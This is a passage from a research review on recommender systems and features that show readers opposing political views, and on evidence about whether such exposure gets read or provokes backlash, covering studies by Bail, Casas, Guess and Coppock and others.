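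Collaborative filtering usually suggests what similar readers liked. Earl and colleagues' method instead finds the eight users whose political profiles are most opposed to the reader's, adds people who resemble those eight, and suggests what they liked. It builds each profile by comparing the slant of what the user has read with an average member of each of Pew's nine political types.

On a given topic, the new method recommended items further from what people had already read than ordinary collaborative filtering did. The average distance rose from 1.00 to 1.64, out of a maximum of 4. The expected share of recommendations that users would click on fell from 0.64 to 0.41. It fell more among the most consistent liberals, from 0.74 to 0.40, than among people with little interest in politics, from 0.41 to 0.37.

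The choice of opponents matters. When the researchers picked them by comparing which articles people had liked, without using the political profiles, core conservatives got technology articles only from very liberal outlets (−2). With the profiles, the average score was −0.91. In effect, the first method kept recommending article D, and the profiles brought the recommendations closer to C. The profiles didn't always work, though. In the sample recommendations, the user's only election article came from a very conservative outlet, and the software responded with another election article from a very conservative outlet.

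The fall in clicks is weak evidence of how real readers would behave, because all 1,000 users in this test were simulated. The researchers used survey answers to set how likely each user was to click on each combination of topic and slant. They assumed that people click less on what they disagree with, and this assumption led to the fall in clicks. Hardy's team used records of real reading, but nobody saw the new recommendations. These tests show only that software can get more varied articles onto the short list.

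### Placing and labelling the item

After choosing an opposing item, the feed has to place it on the screen and label it with the reason it is there. Four products have done this in quite different ways.

| Product | Where the item appears | What the label conveys | Does it still run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Feed, Red Feed (Wall Street Journal, 2016) | Two columns side by side | One column is liberal, the other conservative | Last updated in 2019 |
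| Counterpoint (Washington Post, 2017) | Link below selected opinion pieces | This piece takes a different view | Unclear |
| X's pilot (2025) | In the ordinary feed | People with different perspectives seem to like this post | Unclear after July 2025 |
| CrossWeave (2026) | Pane beside the post on the screen | Which passage responds to which, and how | Public demo in October 2026 |

Only people who got to the end of an opinion piece saw the Post's link, and they were presumably interested in the subject. Reading the other view took another click. MediaPost reported that the paper used AI to help tag pieces with opposing views and wanted to show off the range of its own opinion section.

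That range has since narrowed. In February 2025 the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, announced that the opinion section would support "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to other publishers. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned, according to Washington Square News' *role of the opinion desk* (2025). If Counterpoint still exists, it can only show a reader who finishes a new free-market column an old reply or one from elsewhere.

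Blue Feed, Red Feed showed liberal and conservative Facebook stories side by side, without needing a click or a guess about the user. When it launched in May 2016, visitors could compare the two columns on subjects such as guns, ISIS and Donald Trump, according to infoDOCKET's *New Online Tool* (2016). One of the tool's makers explained in Storybench's *How the WSJ Simulated Liberal Facebook and Conservative Facebook, Side by Side* that the software collected new stories every hour from the sources' public Facebook pages and sorted them with a simple keyword search.

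The columns were deliberately extreme. A source qualified for the red column if a 2015 Facebook study had classified most of the articles people shared from it as "very conservatively aligned", according to the Journal's description, reproduced on Buffalo State library's *Blue Feed, Red Feed* page. The blue column used the same rule for very liberal sources. The Journal warned that neither column was meant to look like a real person's feed. Visitors saw two opposing sides with nothing in between, much like the seating by party that Sunstein expected to harden opinions. They also had to visit the page on purpose, so it probably attracted people already curious about the other side. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Blue Feed, Red Feed* (2021) entry still lists the tool as active but gives 2019 as its last update.

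X tested a label that appears on posts in the ordinary feed, so users don't have to look for it. Starting in June 2025, a few Community Notes contributors in the US were prompted to rate some posts, chosen based on their early likes. They were also asked for reasons, such as that the post helped unify people on a polarizing subject or was just funny, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on*. X wanted to use the answers to help build an algorithm that finds posts liked by people from different perspectives. At first the ratings didn't affect how many people saw a post, according to an X announcement quoted by Social Media Today. From late July, posts with good enough ratings carried a label that only people in the pilot could see.

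This is bridging-based selection. Its label marks agreement, almost the reverse of "a different view on the issue", so it doesn't sort readers into camps. In Dataconomy's *X wants Community Notes to find good posts* (2025), X says it is looking for "ideas, insights, and opinions that bridge perspectives". But a post such as a joke about airport queues could earn the label without teaching anyone what the other side believes.

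It may also be hard for political posts to qualify. Community Notes requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Social Media Today cites an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 73% of notes on political topics never appear. Liking a post is easier than agreeing on a correction to one, so the share of political posts that qualify could be higher.

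CrossWeave does not change the main feed. It adds a permanent pane next to it, filled with posts from other conversations. The selection depends on the post the user is reading and is the same for everyone who reads it. The software picks the post with the best combination of relevance and added value, marks down others that repeat its subtopic or serve the same purpose, and then picks again. Coloured highlights mark the passage that makes each post relevant and show whether it offers evidence, personal experience, a proposal, disagreement or something else. When the user points at a highlight, the matching passage in the original post is highlighted too.

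These labels describe what a post contributes to the argument and leave out the author's politics, so a reader may look at a piece of evidence before working out which side it supports. She can also click through to the original conversation and reply there. As she writes, the software shows her three simulated reactions and disables the "post" button for several seconds.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for variety makes unusual views more prominent, so readers may think those views are more common than they are. Their remedies are to rank popular views higher when other things are equal and to show how many other posts make the same point.

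A label can also explain how the software chose an item. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues built a demo (*Exposing Twitter Users to Contrarian News*, 2017) that displayed three opposing links beside three random ones. Clicking on a link's explanation opened a box showing the weight of each of the five factors behind the recommendation. This partly meets Helberger's demand that readers know how the selection works, although a list of weights would mean little to most of them.

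CrossWeave's demo uses just over 300 reader comments from Reddit, Fox News and *The New York Times*. The team considers a pane good if it helps people reply more thoughtfully to what they are reading, but has left testing this to a future study.

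## Do people read the opposing item when it is offered?

People can scroll past an opposing article in their feed. Those who stop may look at it, open it, read to the end, and like or share it. Researchers have measured each of these behaviours, and opposing items do much better on some than on others.

### Two kinds of reader

In 2010 Sean Munson and Paul Resnick tested how satisfied people were with collections of political opinion pieces that mixed agreeable and challenging items in different proportions. They found that some readers were "diversity-seeking" and others were "challenge-averse". Highlighting the agreeable items didn't make the challenge-averse readers more satisfied overall. If readers divide like this, a feature that shows everyone the same proportion of opposing content will annoy some and give others less than they want.

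Three years later, Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, tried to change what Americans read by showing them how lopsided their reading was. They suspected that many people believe in hearing both sides but don't notice how rarely they do. Their browser extension, Balancer, showed a figure on a tightrope who seemed about to fall when the user's reading that week leaned too far one way. It also suggested sites from the centre or the other side.

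The first version of the experiment failed because participants opened too few stories. In autumn 2011, 178 people installed an extension that tracked the stories they opened from Digg and Reddit, where users vote on links. The median user opened 0.4 stories a day, and only six people read enough in three months to complete the experiment. Munson and his colleagues thought the others might have been content to skim the summaries.

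The second version counted visits to news and opinion sites, each with a score for its political leaning. By November 2012, 990 people had installed it and filled in a survey. A control group did not see the tightrope-walker feedback for the first 28 days. Among users whose reading leaned left, those with feedback moved 0.28 points to the right on an 11-point scale, and those without it moved 0.15. For a typical user in this group, who made about 187 visits every four weeks, the difference equals about four extra visits to a strongly conservative site or 20 to a neutral one. Most users barely changed, while a minority changed a lot, and neither personality nor politics predicted who would. In the much smaller group whose reading leaned right, the feedback had no detectable effect.

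The effect is small, and these people were unusually willing to read opposing views, since they had all chosen to install a tool for balancing their reading. Some may have improved their scores just by reading more neutral news, without reading anything from the other side.

### Varied opinions at the end of an article

Balancer mostly told people about choices they had already made, but Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, changed what readers could choose next. They worked with Blendle, a Dutch service that carries articles from many publishers, and picked 2,076 users who often followed its recommendations. Over two weeks, they placed three suggested opinion pieces below each of 24 articles. One group of users got the pieces most relevant to the topic, and the other got pieces that differed as much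 as possible in how they defined the problem, the causes they gave, how they judged it and the solutions they proposed.

For every 100 people who finished the original article, the relevant set got 31 clicks and the varied set got 25. Individual relevant articles got 11 clicks and varied ones got 8.7, a difference too small to rule out chance. People who opened a varied article were about as likely to finish it and mark it as a favourite as people who opened a relevant one.

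Variety reduced clicks by about a fifth, while the simulated readers in Earl's test clicked about a third less on opposing recommendations. Some people in the Dutch test may have skipped the varied pieces because they strayed from the subject, rather than because they disagreed with them. In an earlier test without readers, choosing articles purely for variety had cut their relevance score from 0.58 to 0.27.

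The experiment also didn't quite test counterpoints, because the software had no information about readers' views and the articles weren't labeled as disagreeing with them. Eighteen of the 24 articles were about coronavirus. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to offer a range of opinions in a news app, but it doesn't show how readers respond to links labeled as opposing views.

Among the varied pieces, those with a picture got more clicks than those without, and those with more hearts also tended to get more clicks. Neither pattern was clear in the group that got relevant pieces. The hearts may not have caused the clicks, because good articles attract both hearts and readers.

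### The pull of the top slot

Position bias is the tendency to choose items near the top of a list because of where they are, so moving an item up is an obvious way to get people to read it. Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2022), in *Nudging towards news diversity*, proposed five diversity nudges and a framework for weighing their benefits and limits. Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *Nudges for news recommenders*, tested two nudges on environmental stories for a week in a British news app. When the stories had a prominent position, people chose them more often, engaged with them more and remembered more of them. Making the stories less complex had no such effect. However, the study tested a neglected subject, and environmental news isn't necessarily opposing content.

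In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) compared how an article's place in a list and its politics affect what people click. In May and June 2025, they asked 432 Americans for their views on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants then saw ten articles about a single event, in random order, with two from each of five political positions between far left and far right. Every headline was labelled left, centre or right, and participants had to click on one.

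Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article, nine steps above the bottom one, was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked (1.09⁹). People with strong views chose articles from their exact political position 30% of the time, about 1.5 times the 20% expected by chance.

Position can therefore cancel out a fairly strong political preference. A reader might pick a like-minded article twice as often as an opposing one in the same position. If the opposing article is at the top of the list and the like-minded one is at the bottom, she is slightly more likely to pick the opposing one (2.2 against 2).

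In a follow-up, *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) added the like and share counts that social media sites display. In March 2026, 166 Americans chose from lists of articles without these counts. In September, 204 others chose from the same articles with randomly assigned counts. Each person made four choices, for a total of 1,480.

The researchers scored each article by adding three parts: how much people with the reader's stance favour articles that share it, how high the article is in the list, and the logarithm of its number of likes. An article's chance of being clicked is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all ten articles. The parts add up in the exponent, so each one multiplies the odds of a click and the researchers could compare their strength directly.

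With ten articles, each would get 10% of the clicks if people chose at random. The actual shares in the September experiment were quite different:

| Article | Share of clicks |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the list | 7.8% |
| Top of the list | 17.8% |
| Fewest likes | 7.2% |
| Most likes | 21.0% |

Like counts predicted people's choices better than either politics or position did, although all three together predicted them best. For immigration, adding politics didn't clearly improve the predictions. But the researchers had deliberately used a wide range of like counts, from a handful to about a thousand, to make the differences obvious.

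Everyone in these experiments had to click on something, which is a more serious limitation for studying counterpoints. The results show which article people choose when they are going to read one, but someone using a real feed can ignore all ten.

An article's rank also affects how many likes it gets, and those likes can affect its rank. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' 2025 experiment, about half of the people with extreme views said they would like or share the article they had opened, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. The researchers then recruited 1,534 people for another experiment, in which each person's choices changed the ranking that later participants saw. One version had a single ranking based on clicks. The other had separate rankings for left, centre and right, and counted a like or share as 100 extra clicks.

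Opposing articles ranked lower in the separate rankings. Moderate-left articles had an average position of 4.7 in the shared ranking but 7.0 in the ranking for right-leaning users. For left-leaning users, moderate-right articles fell from 6.7 to 7.6. Fewer people click on a lower-ranked article, so fewer can like it, which pushes it lower still. The experiment changed personalization and the reward for likes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the team's simulations, both increased the divide. A counterpoint with a fixed place on the page, like the Post's link below a column, would avoid this cycle.

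### Looking without liking

People read in private, but their likes and shares are public and mostly used to show approval. In *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built an imitation social media site to separate the two. They define attention as an intentional act to see more of a post, and engagement as a visible response, such as a like or share.

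The experiment ran once in the UK, with 100 posts by parliamentary candidates, and three times in the US, with 120 posts by senators. Half of the posts leaned left and half leaned right. Participants had two minutes to scroll through the posts, which appeared in random order. Each post broke off after about 100 characters, and participants could click "Read more", "Like" or "Share".

People's politics were only weakly related to which posts they opened. Someone one standard deviation (SD) further to the right than another participant had only about 8% higher odds of opening a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one. For likes and shares, the odds were about 90% higher. If a person in the middle opened and liked equal numbers of each, someone one SD to their right would open roughly 52 right-leaning posts for every 48 left-leaning ones, but like roughly 66 for every 34. In the American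 sample that best matched the country's population, the odds of liking a right-leaning post more than tripled.

Public reactions, such as the retweets Garimella's team measured, can understate people's interest in opposing views. Engagement-based ranking that gives likes a lot of weight may therefore stop showing people things they were reading without reacting publicly.

Barrie's participants seem much more open-minded than D'Ignazi's, who favoured their own side even when they were only choosing what to read. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. Barrie's participants could open as many short posts as they liked, which took only a second each, whereas D'Ignazi's had to pick one article out of ten. D'Ignazi's participants also saw a political label on every headline, while Barrie's had to work out a post's leaning from its opening words. Barrie and colleagues acknowledge that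 people might avoid opposing posts more on a real platform, where names and pictures make the politics clearer. Labelling a post as a counterpoint would make its politics even clearer.

### When disagreement attracts engagement

People can engage with a post without approving of it. In an experiment reported in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) showed about a million American Facebook users posts for Color of Change, a racial justice organisation. Everyone saw the same posts, but with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Real Facebook users had written the comments in response to an earlier campaign.

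People could see that there were comments but had to expand the post to read them. Of every 10,000 people who saw a post without comments, about 25 expanded it. Comments raised this to about 30, whichever side they took. Opposing comments then increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments, and clicks to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect on any of these.

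This result is hard to compare with Barrie's, in which people engaged mostly with their own side. Writing an angry reply counts as engagement on Facebook, while Barrie's participants could only like or share. The Facebook comments were also "opposing" in the sense that they disagreed with the post, not necessarily with the reader. Their effects were largest in conservative areas, where many readers probably agreed with them, so some of the extra activity may have come from people pleased to find their own view.

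When Donati and Song repeated the test in an online survey, both kinds of comment made people look at the posts for longer, but the opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. A website that judged the opposing comments by engagement alone would therefore have considered them a success. These comments also made Democrats angrier and less curious than they made Republicans.

### More supply, but for whom?

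Experiments usually observe people for a few minutes, but Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, followed every registered reader of a major European newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. The newspaper's editors chose nearly everything on its website, so readers saw almost the same selection whatever their politics.

Yan and Miller used a language model to classify articles by the side they took on the economy, globalisation and the environment. They estimated each reader's leaning on these subjects from about three months of reading, then looked at what happened when the newspaper published more articles from the other side. The number of these articles changed from week to week with the news and the editors' plans. To separate its effect from changes in what readers wanted, they combined these weekly changes with the topics each person had usually read.

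People read the extra opposing articles. The opposing share of their reading rose at least one for one with the supply on all three subjects, and they didn't read less from their own side.

But the increase came mostly from people whose reading was already balanced. This fits Munson and Resnick's division between readers who seek diversity and readers who avoid challenges. A counterpoint feature could therefore raise the average number of opposing articles people read while hardly reaching the one-sided readers Sunstein worried about, and a site that reports only the average would miss this.

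Yan and Miller also found that one more click in a week on an article written in emotional, us-versus-them language increased the time a reader spent on the site by about 12%. In ordinary weeks, the extra click didn't make the reader any more likely to subscribe. Around a national election, it reduced the chance that the reader would subscribe that week by 1.6 percentage points.

That last figure can't apply to the typical reader, whose weekly chance of subscribing was only 0.63%. It is an estimate for people who read more of these articles because of the election, and it concerns hostile language from either side, not opposing views in general. Still, it gives publishers a reason not to choose their counterpoints by clicks, since the reply that attracts the most readers may also make them think less of the paper.

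### Letting readers set the mix

If readers differ so much in how much disagreement they want, a site could let them choose. Sunstein liked the idea of a slider that would bring more surprises into a Facebook feed. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested something similar in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024). In late 2021 they gave 102 Americans a personalised news recommender for about an hour. Everyone could vote articles up or down, but only half could also see what the software had inferred about their politics on 11 topics and move sliders to get more articles from the left or right.

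The researchers measured how extreme the recommended articles were on a scale from 0 (all from the centre) to 2 (all from the far left or far right). People who started with fairly extreme recommendations used the sliders to make them less extreme, by about 0.4 on average. Those who started with the mildest recommendations made theirs more extreme, by 0.15. Each group had only about 17 people, but the pattern suggests that many readers want political articles that are somewhat extreme, but not too extreme.

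People didn't use the sliders to get a wider range of views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the political diversity of the recommendations fell by 0.17 with sliders and by 0.16 without them. News can become milder without becoming more varied. Ten articles from the centre, for example, are less extreme than five far-left and five far-right articles, but also less varied. Many people who moved away from the extremes moved towards the centre rather than the other side.

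People also misjudged how varied their reading had been. After 30 articles, those without sliders tended to agree that they had seen a diverse range of political views. Liu and colleagues then showed them a chart of the articles' political leanings and asked again, and agreement fell sharply. A reader who sets a slider by feel may therefore end up with a much less balanced feed than she thinks.

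## Does exposure to opposing views provoke a backlash?

If people do read an opposing article, it may make them hold their own views more firmly. This worry is older than the internet. In *The People's Choice* (1944), a book about how voters decide in a presidential campaign, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet noticed "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard and moved the other way. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, which Guess and Coppock (2018) review in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

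### Why an argument might have the opposite effect

One explanation for backlash is counter-arguing. A supporter of rent control who reads a column against it may think of replies, including some that are new to her. If this leaves her with more reasons to support rent control than she had before, her support may grow. If this explanation is right, backlash should be most common among people who know a lot about politics, because they can think of more replies.

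People also tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports their side. In a famous 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave college students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Afterwards, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more supportive, and opponents said they had become more opposed. But every student saw mixed evidence, so the experiment can't show what they would have said after reading something else, or nothing.

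A third explanation is group identity. Dan Kahan, who studies how people judge risks such as climate change, argues that rejecting a scientific finding can be a rational way to show loyalty to one's group. A reader who sees an opposing article as an attack on her group may respond by becoming more loyal to it.

Backlash can occur even when people reason without bias. Suppose a voter is 60% sure that a new housing law would help tenants. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a landlords' newspaper will attack the law if it would help tenants, and a 40% chance if it wouldn't. An attack is therefore evidence that the law would help tenants, and although the article was meant to turn her against the law, it should raise her confidence to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 75%.

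Guess and Coppock point out that none of these theories implies that backlash must happen. A biased reader who gives an opposing argument only half the weight it deserves will still move towards it, but half as far as a neutral reader would. Backlash happens only if the reader's counterarguments or resentment outweigh the argument.

### When more exposure unites people and when it divides them

In one simulation, the outcome depends heavily on whether opposing views attract or repel people. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) simulates 200 people, each with an opinion between −1 and 1, who divide their attention between neighbours and a feed showing the opinions of ten others.

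In one version, people moved towards opinions within 0.3 of their own and ignored the rest. In another, they also moved away from any opinion in their feed that was at least 0.9 from their own. Someone at 0.5 would move towards a post at 0.7 and ignore one at 0 in both versions, but a post at −0.5 would push her further out only in the second.

When people's opinions could only move towards each other, a feed chosen without regard to those opinions brought them closer together. Without the feed, people who moved around little ended up in about seven clusters of opinion. When they gave 20–30% of their attention to the feed, the number of clusters fell to just over three, because people came across similar views from outside their neighbourhood.

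When people could also repel each other, the feed that ignored opinions divided them the most. It produced a score of 0.98 on the polarization scale Araújo used, where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means half the population is at each extreme. A feed that preferred opinions about 0.8 away from the user's, to imitate a platform that promotes controversy, produced 0.89. The feed that mostly showed people similar opinions produced 0.66.

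Once people have split into two camps, say at −0.6 and 0.6, the camps are 1.2 apart, which is too far for them to attract each other. The model's repulsion strength is 0.4, and people give 60% of their attention to the feed. If half the feed comes from the other camp, each camp moves outwards at 0.4 × 1.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.144 per unit of time. The feed of similar opinions takes only 0.8% of its posts from the other camp, so the speed is about 0.002, some 60 times slower. In this version of the model, opposing posts therefore push the camps apart, and hiding those posts slows the movement.

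A platform can't use the model to find out which kind of population it has. Araújo did not fit the model's numbers to data, and he calls the evidence for repulsion, in which people move away from those they disagree with, mixed. The supporting study he cites was about teenagers' taste in clothes, while controlled laboratory experiments found little sign of repulsion. The simulated users also react to everything they see, whereas real users can scroll past posts. But Araújo suggests that repulsion might explain the result of a well-known experiment on Twitter.

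### A month of tweets from the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017, a survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans in the US who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Each got $11 for answering a survey about their politics and media habits and giving their Twitter name.

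A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group of them another $11 to follow an automated account, or bot, for a month. They told participants that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans got a liberal one. Following the bot for 30 days would have put about 720 opposing messages in a participant's feed.

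The messages came from a pool of 4,176 accounts belonging to politicians, commentators, news organisations and nonprofit groups. The researchers built the pool by starting with elected officials and presidential candidates and looking at whom they followed. They used these links to place every account on a scale from liberal to conservative, then divided the scale into seven parts. The liberal bot drew messages at random from the three most liberal parts, and the conservative bot from the three most conservative.

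Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets. The bots also tweeted a picture of an animal twice a day, and the weekly survey asked which animal it was. The bots deleted the pictures before each survey so that people couldn't look up the answer. Everyone got $12 for repeating the original survey at the end. Someone who did everything could earn $52 in total.

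About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans who got the offer accepted it. The researchers measured the effect by asking people to rate ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. Positive numbers in the table mean people became more conservative than those who weren't offered a bot, and negative numbers mean they became more liberal.

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
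| Everyone offered the bot | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Followed it for the whole month | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Answered some of the weekly questions correctly | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| Answered all of them correctly | +0.60 | −0.14 |

Republicans moved away from the views they were shown. The intention-to-treat effect was a shift of 0.12, or 0.11 standard deviations, which is about what would result if each Republican answered one of the ten questions one step more conservatively. None of the changes among Democrats was statistically significant.

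The numbers grow down the table mostly because the researchers in effect divided the same 0.12 by a smaller and smaller share of people, rather than because people who paid more attention had a stronger backlash. For example, 121 of the 316 Republicans who got the offer, or 38%, answered some of the questions correctly, and 0.12 ÷ 0.38 is about 0.31. The 0.60 is for the only 53 Republicans who answered every question correctly, and it is too high if the bot also affected people who read the tweets but got an answer wrong.

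Bail and colleagues warned against applying their results to independents, people who rarely use Twitter, Americans in general or other countries. They also noted that people might ignore opposing messages if they weren't paid to read them.

The researchers also couldn't explain why the Republicans had moved. The cause might have been seeing more political content of any kind, or seeing more tweets by women and members of ethnic minorities, whom the liberal bot retweeted. Republicans may also have been reacting against elites, since political leaders and commentators tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters. Any of these could have produced the same result even if opposing arguments don't cause backlash.

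### Six visits to the other side's websites

If opposing views generally cause backlash, the most partisan websites should be likely to provoke it. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) tested this by asking American liberals to read Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and American conservatives to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation.

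Of the 958 participants, 639 were in the reading group and the rest did nothing extra. Every other day for 12 days, readers visited one of the three sites and chose an article about politics. They pasted its address into a survey, wrote a short reaction and rated its quality. About two-thirds complied fully each time. Their browsing records show they spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on these articles, compared with 40 seconds on a typical visit to a news page.

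Casas and colleagues expected no backlash on average, because most people don't have firm positions on policy, but they did expect one among people with strong political identities. They asked 15 questions about the economy, climate change, guns, immigration and Donald Trump's presidency, and found that opinions didn't harden, either on average or among people with strong political identities. People who completed at least five of the six visits became slightly more moderate on guns.

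The researchers also expected people to become more hostile, but readers felt no worse about the other party or about people with the opposite ideology. They did show small signs of hostility towards people who disagreed with them on particular issues. For example, they felt colder towards those with different views on immigration, and were more likely to call those who disagreed about the economy stupid. But the researchers measured three kinds of feeling towards seven groups, and with 21 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if the articles had no effect. The signs of hostility disappeared once the researchers corrected for this.

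The articles also had no clear effect on support for compromise or free speech, on trust in institutions, or on whether people thought the other party wanted to harm the country. Readers' written reactions help explain why so little changed. Fewer than 10% used uncivil language, and for five of the six sites, more than half of the reactions were neutral or positive. On average, readers didn't find the sites particularly extreme. One Democrat who read a conservative writer on the Second World War and China came away with "a new grain of respect for Trump".

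This is good evidence against a strong, general backlash, but it doesn't directly contradict the Twitter result. The main analysis combined liberals and conservatives, and only about 39% of the reading group were in the conservative half. If the conservatives had moved by 0.11 SD, like Bail's Republicans, and the liberals hadn't moved, the average would have been about 0.04 SD. An experiment that ended with 784 people would probably miss an effect that small. Readers also chose their own articles, so they could avoid the ones most likely to annoy them.

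### Looking for backfire in surveys

Survey experiments let researchers control exactly what each person sees. Guess and Coppock ran three in the US and asked people about their views beforehand to look for backlash among those most opposed to the message.

The experiment on gun control took place in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 people saw invented research suggesting that gun laws reduced deaths, research suggesting the opposite, or nothing. Most of the effects were close to zero. The clearest was among supporters of stricter laws, where evidence against the laws reduced the share who still supported them by about seven percentage points.

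In a study of views on the minimum wage, 1,169 people recruited online watched videos that argued for or against raising it, or videos that did neither. Supporters who watched two videos against an increase lowered their preferred minimum wage by about $1.70 an hour, compared with supporters who watched one video from each side. Opponents who watched two videos in favour raised theirs by about $0.60, although this result was less certain.

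The last experiment used the death penalty materials from 1979 but added comparisons missing from Lord, Ross and Lepper's study. Some of the 686 participants read two reports that agreed, some read two that conflicted, and others read two inconclusive ones. Opponents of the death penalty became more likely to believe that it deters crime after reading evidence that it does. People who read conflicting reports did not end up significantly further apart than people who read inconclusive ones.

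Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates across the three experiments, covering supporters and opponents, messages for and against, and six survey measures. Of these, 23 were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant, and the one exception was tiny. The estimates aren't independent, because the same people answered more than one question, but the pattern would still be surprising if backlash were common. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected some participant counts and a misprinted table without changing the conclusions.

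Other researchers have tested whether corrections of false political claims backfire. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading that none had been found. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tried the same approach on many other topics. They told Poynter in 2016 that months of work on thousands of people had produced no consistent evidence of backfire.

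Guess and Coppock report that an early version of the study covered 36 issues and found a backfire effect on one. The final version covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and no correction backfired. Liberals responded significantly to the correction on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). These results show that people can accept an inconvenient fact, but a counterpoint usually argues for a policy, which they can reject without disputing any facts.

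More recent work is also cautious about claims of backfire. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026), a study of vaccine misinformation in Japan, cites a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín. The meta-analysis pooled earlier studies and did not find that corrections generally do harm. How well corrections worked depended on the topic, setting and audience.

One counterexample comes from *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), in which people discussed policies with a chatbot that used only factual information but argued from a particular set of values. Some participants whose position clashed with those values said they had become more committed to it. This may be real backlash, perhaps because the chatbot seemed to threaten their values. But in any group, some people's answers will shift in each direction for unrelated reasons,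 so a few participants becoming more committed isn't enough to show that the conversation caused the change.

### Why did the Twitter experiment turn out differently?

One possible reason is the source of the messages. Bail's bots shared tweets from politicians and commentators as well as news organisations, while Casas's participants read articles. An article has room to give reasons, whereas a politician's tweet often just reminds readers which side he is on. This fits the idea that people react against threats to their group. It also fits the simpler explanation that they react to insults, in which case the cause would be hostile content rather than opposing views. But neither experiment varied the type of source, and the articles came from some of the most partisan sites in the country.

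The amount of exposure also differed greatly. Bail's participants could see 720 tweets in a month, while Casas's read about six articles in 12 days, and most survey experiments last only minutes. Someone might consider one opposing argument calmly but get tired of hearing from the other side 24 times a day. Casas and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had less exposure than Bail's. Readers who occasionally see a counterpoint at the end of an article would get an amount of exposure much closer to that in Casas's study than in Bail's.

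Differences in what researchers measured explain less. Bail mainly measured opinions on policy, so his result doesn't show whether Republicans came to dislike Democrats more. Casas measured both opinions and feelings and found no clear backlash in either. The difference between opinions and feelings does matter for comparisons with Levy's experiment on Facebook, in which opposing news made people less hostile without changing their opinions.

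Payment doesn't explain the difference either, since both experiments gave people incentives to read things they would normally have skipped. Casas's participants also had to write a reaction to each article, which should, if anything, have encouraged them to argue back. But payment limits what a platform can learn from either experiment, because the people most likely to resent an opposing item may also be the most likely to ignore it when nobody is paying them.

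If the liberal bot had no effect, a difference as large as the one among Republicans would appear in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The researchers had also predicted in advance that backlash would be more likely among conservatives, so they didn't just search the data for a group that moved. But the estimate is imprecise. The data are reasonably consistent with a shift anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.21 points, and the low end of that range is close to zero.

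The case for a general backlash is therefore weak. Its best evidence from everyday social media use is one experiment in which people saw many tweets, and the average effect was small and limited to one party. By contrast, in Casas's experiment and dozens of tests in surveys, people shifted their views towards the information or barely changed them.

The wider literature doesn't show that exposure reliably brings people together, either. According to a snurb.info report on a 2024 conference talk, an unfinished review of 63 articles on exposure to opposing views found that about 31% reported a direct reduction in polarization and 42% reported no direct effect. The studies that found a reduction were mostly surveys taken at a single point in time, which can't show whether opposing views make people moderate or moderate people are more willing to read them. The studies that found no effect mainly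 used experiments or followed the same people over time, which are better ways to tell.

Even when the average effect is near zero, a minority can harden their views while others soften theirs. Guess and Coppock stress that their experiments can't rule this out. They also suspect that backlash may be more likely where the two sides routinely insult each other, a condition that none of their three experiments reproduced. A platform testing a counterpoint feature would therefore need to check its effect separately on the most partisan users in each party before concluding that it is harmless.

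## What happens when opposing sources are added to people's news?

Even if backlash is uncommon, opposing sources may not do any good. A survey that shows people a single article can't settle this, so researchers have changed the news people get in everyday life. They have added opposing outlets to Facebook feeds, cut back like-minded posts, and paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN.

### An offer to follow the other side

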